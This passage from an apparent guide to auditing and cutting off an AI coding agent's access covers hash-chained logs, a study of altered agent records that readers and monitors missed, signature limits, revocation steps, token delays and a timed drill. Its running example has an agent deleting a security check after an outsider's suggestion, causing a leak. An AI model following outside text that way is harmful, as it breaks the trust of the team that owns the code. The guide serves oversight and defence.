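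An administrator with the key could also rebuild the whole chain. Alice's team can make this detectable by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. Without a step like this, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes, anyone relying on the log still has to trust its operator. Signatures let the auditor check records without holding a key that could forge them. In a system that Nian and colleagues describe, policy checks and signed, chained records together added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds per call.

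### What a valid log can leave out

Hashes and signatures protect whatever the program wrote in the record, even if it was false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the program surrounding a coding agent so that it omitted a model reply from its record in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The record's hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that outsiders could check without trusting the program that wrote it. One unmodified program, SWE-agent, lost content in 19 of 28 runs with one model. For example, when the model sent several tool calls at once, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Those calls never ran, but an investigator would still want to know what the model had tried. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader,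 nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

Even careful readers miss many altered records. One AI examiner noticed 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, while human readers voting in groups of three noticed 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. Dai and colleagues designed the alterations to be hard to spot, so cruder tampering might be noticed more often.

A second record, written by a separate program, helped much more. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between the agent's program and its model, then checked each record against the other. In a test whose rules they had fixed in advance, this check exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

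Alice's team can compare its gateway's log with the code host's in the same way. If a push appears only in the code host's log, somebody bypassed the gateway or the gateway lost a record. If it appears only in the gateway's log, the push may have failed. The comparison can't reveal an action missing from both logs, such as a direct connection to a service that keeps no log.

Zhao and colleagues recommend deciding what would settle a claim before opening the logs. For example, to check a claim that every branch the agent pushed in November complied with version 23 of the policy, the team should first name the records it needs, who writes them and what would count as a violation. One confirmed violation disproves the claim, but proving it requires evidence that no push is missing from the records. If a storage fault destroyed the records for one afternoon, it may be impossible to tell whether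 the claim is true.

### What a signature proves

People often use the same log entry to support three claims. A signature is good evidence for the first, weaker evidence for the second and very weak evidence for the third.

| Claim | What a valid signature proves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The request used the agent's credential | Something that could use the agent's private key signed the request | Whether the agent or a thief was using the key |
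| The repair agent's program made the request | With attestation, that the identity service issued the credential to a process that met the registered conditions | Whether another process gained use of the key; which copy acted, if copies share a key |
| Alice is responsible | At most, that somebody used her key to request or approve the action | What she understood, and how far others share the responsibility |

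A bearer token is weaker still. The token server's signature shows that the token is genuine, but the sender signs nothing.

In the trace, Alice requested the fix, Ben approved it, the team allowed edits to `access.py`, and an outsider suggested deleting the check. The log can establish most of these facts, but people still have to decide who should answer for the leak. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that accountability requires someone who can question those involved and demand a correction, and that a log is only evidence for that process. Of the 63 public papers and documents they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records, two described recovery and one described a way to challenge an action. They chose technically detailed documents, so the sample isn't representative, and companies may have procedures they don't publish.

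Alice could also ask the agent why it removed the check, but its answer would be weak evidence, like the "confession" at PocketOS. The model might repeat the explanation in the bug report. Text that the model wrote before the edit is somewhat more useful, because later questions can't have influenced it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record such reasoning, including rejected plans. This record can help Alice find which file or report to examine, but it may omit whatever determined the model's choice. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026), which traces actions to earlier material in an agent's history, cautions that its results don't establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility to individuals. Replaying the task with and without the outsider's sentence is a better test of why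 the agent removed the check.

### Privacy and the volume of records

If the agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and each record takes 2 kilobytes, the log grows by about 1.5 gigabytes a year. Saving 100 kilobytes of conversation with every call adds another 73 gigabytes a year. Storage for one agent is affordable either way, but the larger log may contain passwords, customers' details and private remarks by colleagues. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes sending prompts, responses and tool calls to a company's own log collector. The company then has a separate copy that needs the same protection as the original.

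The team can keep the short records for a year, say, and the full text for 30 days. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* classes the text of questions and answers as sensitive, but not most identifiers. Anyone who wants to read the full text should have to give a reason, and each reading should be logged. Otherwise, managers could easily use the agent's log to monitor staff.

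Deleting old text would normally break a hash chain that covers it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the text and chaining only its hash and the decision. The team can then erase the encrypted text without breaking the chain. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, can still reveal it, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

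### Withdrawing access

If Alice's team suspects that somebody has hijacked the agent or stolen its credentials, it should withdraw access in this order.

1. Stop every copy of the agent and any schedule that would restart it. Tell the gateway to refuse the agent's calls. Pause the containers and keep them, since their memory may help the investigation.
2. Disable the agent's identity by removing its SPIRE entry and suspending the accounts listed in the registry. If the identity still works, the agent or a thief can replace each token as soon as the team revokes it.
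3. Revoke the agent's access and refresh tokens, including any in the credential broker.
4. Close open sessions. A database may check a login only when a connection opens, so suspending the account may not end a query that is already running. Some OpenClaw connections outlived a token change in the same way.
5. Find every agent that received work from this one. Alice can search the token server's log for the task number, stop the review agent's part of the task and revoke its tokens.
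6. Replace every secret that the agent could have read. The gateway's log shows what the agent read through its tools, while the inventory shows what was within its reach. The team should use the longer list.

The team should replace the secrets last, because an agent that is still running could read the new ones. The team should also look for anything the agent created, such as access keys, scheduled jobs or unmerged branches. On Google Cloud, deleting an agent leaves its permission entries in place, so administrators have to remove them by hand.

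When a team routinely replaces credentials, the old ones often keep working for a grace period. The Coalition for Secure AI permits this for operations already under way but favours fast revocation when the risk is high. After a suspected theft, the team should accept that revocation will cause some work to fail. An ordinary bad edit may need only the first step and a correction.

### How long a revoked token still works

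Suppose the token server issues a 15-minute token at 14:00 and Alice's team revokes it at 14:03. The code host checks the token's signature and expiry time without contacting the token server, so it will accept the token until 14:15, 12 minutes after the team revoked it.

Token exchange can extend the delay. If a second token server also checks tokens offline, a thief could exchange the revoked token at 14:14 for a new one that lasts until 14:29. Another exchange at 14:28 could extend access to 14:43. A token server can prevent this by making each new token expire no later than the one exchanged for it.

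| How the service checks a 15-minute token | Longest delay after revocation | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, by signature and expiry | 15 minutes, plus any allowance for inaccurate clocks | None while everything is normal |
| Asks the token server on every request | Almost none | The service depends on the token server being available |
| Asks, then reuses the answer for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | The same, but with fewer requests |
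| Downloads a list of revoked tokens every minute | About a minute | Every service has to fetch and apply the list |
| Receives a message when somebody revokes a token | Usually seconds | The message may not arrive |

The gateway can block the agent immediately, whatever the services do. The delay matters mainly when a thief contacts a service directly or another agent has a token of its own. Alice's team could require an online check for pushing code and accept offline checks for reading issues.

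Waiting for an agent's certificate to expire would be too slow a way to withdraw its access, because SPIRE's certificates last an hour by default and Google Cloud's agent certificates last 24 hours. AWS recommends being able to revoke an agent's identity within minutes, using either a list of revoked certificates or a service that reports whether a certificate is still valid.

### Shared security signals

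A company can't switch off an account at another company, but it can send that company a warning. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines a standard way to send these warnings, and a related profile, CAEP, defines specific messages such as "session revoked". If the outside issue tracker supports both, withdrawing access could work as follows.

1. The tracker subscribes in advance to events from the identity provider at Alice's company.
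2. The team disables the repair agent, and the identity provider sends the tracker a signed message that identifies the agent and the type of event.
3. The tracker verifies the signature and finds the matching account.
4. It closes the agent's sessions and stops accepting its tokens.

The signature proves who sent the message but does not force the tracker to act. The tracker may also list the agent under another name, or have a record only of the person the agent works for. If the tracker closes all of Alice's sessions, it locks her out along with the agent. The two companies therefore need to agree on identifiers and responses before an incident. They also need a plan for lost messages, such as a short token lifetime.

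The Coalition for Secure AI wants programs to subscribe to revocation events. This is hard to arrange if the tracker has passed work to a third company that Alice's company has never dealt with. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard for managing accounts across systems, as a possible way to revoke agents' identities, but their planned project initially excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. They also ask how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and link actions to a person's authorisation, which suggests NIST didn't consider either problem settled in February.

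Records are also harder to connect across companies. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, responsible for keeping their logs consistent. But when two companies' agents deal with each other directly, there may be no such layer. Each company then has only its own logs, and may have legal or commercial reasons not to share them. Alice's company can at least require its suppliers by contract to record a common task number and to provide the matching records after an incident.

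### A timed drill

A reviewer can test all this on a copy of the system with invented data. Before starting, the reviewer plants a harmless bad edit in one of the agent's pull requests and a fake password in a file the agent can read. The reviewer then opens a database session as the agent, gives the review agent a task and saves a copy of each agent's token. The reviewer also keeps the matching private keys, to test revocation separately from proof of possession.

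Timing starts when the reviewer gives the pull request's number to somebody who didn't build the agent. The times below are reasonable targets for a small team, which can shorten them after the first attempt.

| Deadline | What the team should have done | How the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Stopped every copy of the agent | The gateway's log shows no further permitted calls |
| 10 minutes | Disabled the identity, revoked the tokens and closed the sessions | The agent can't get a new token, and the open database session has ended |
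| 25 minutes | Cut off remaining access, including the review agent's | Both saved tokens, tried every ten seconds, have stopped working at every service |
| 45 minutes | Traced the edit | The team can name the instance, the task, the person it acted for, the policy version, the approver and the bug report |
| 60 minutes | Replaced the fake password | The old one no longer works |

The reviewer should record when each service last accepted a saved token, because a thief could have kept using the token until the last service stopped accepting it. Alice should have been able to log in throughout.

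Afterwards, the reviewer can change one record in a copy of the gateway's log, delete another and remove the newest ten. The team should detect all three changes. Finally, the reviewer can push a branch with a test credential, bypassing the gateway, and time how long anyone takes to notice that the two logs don't match.
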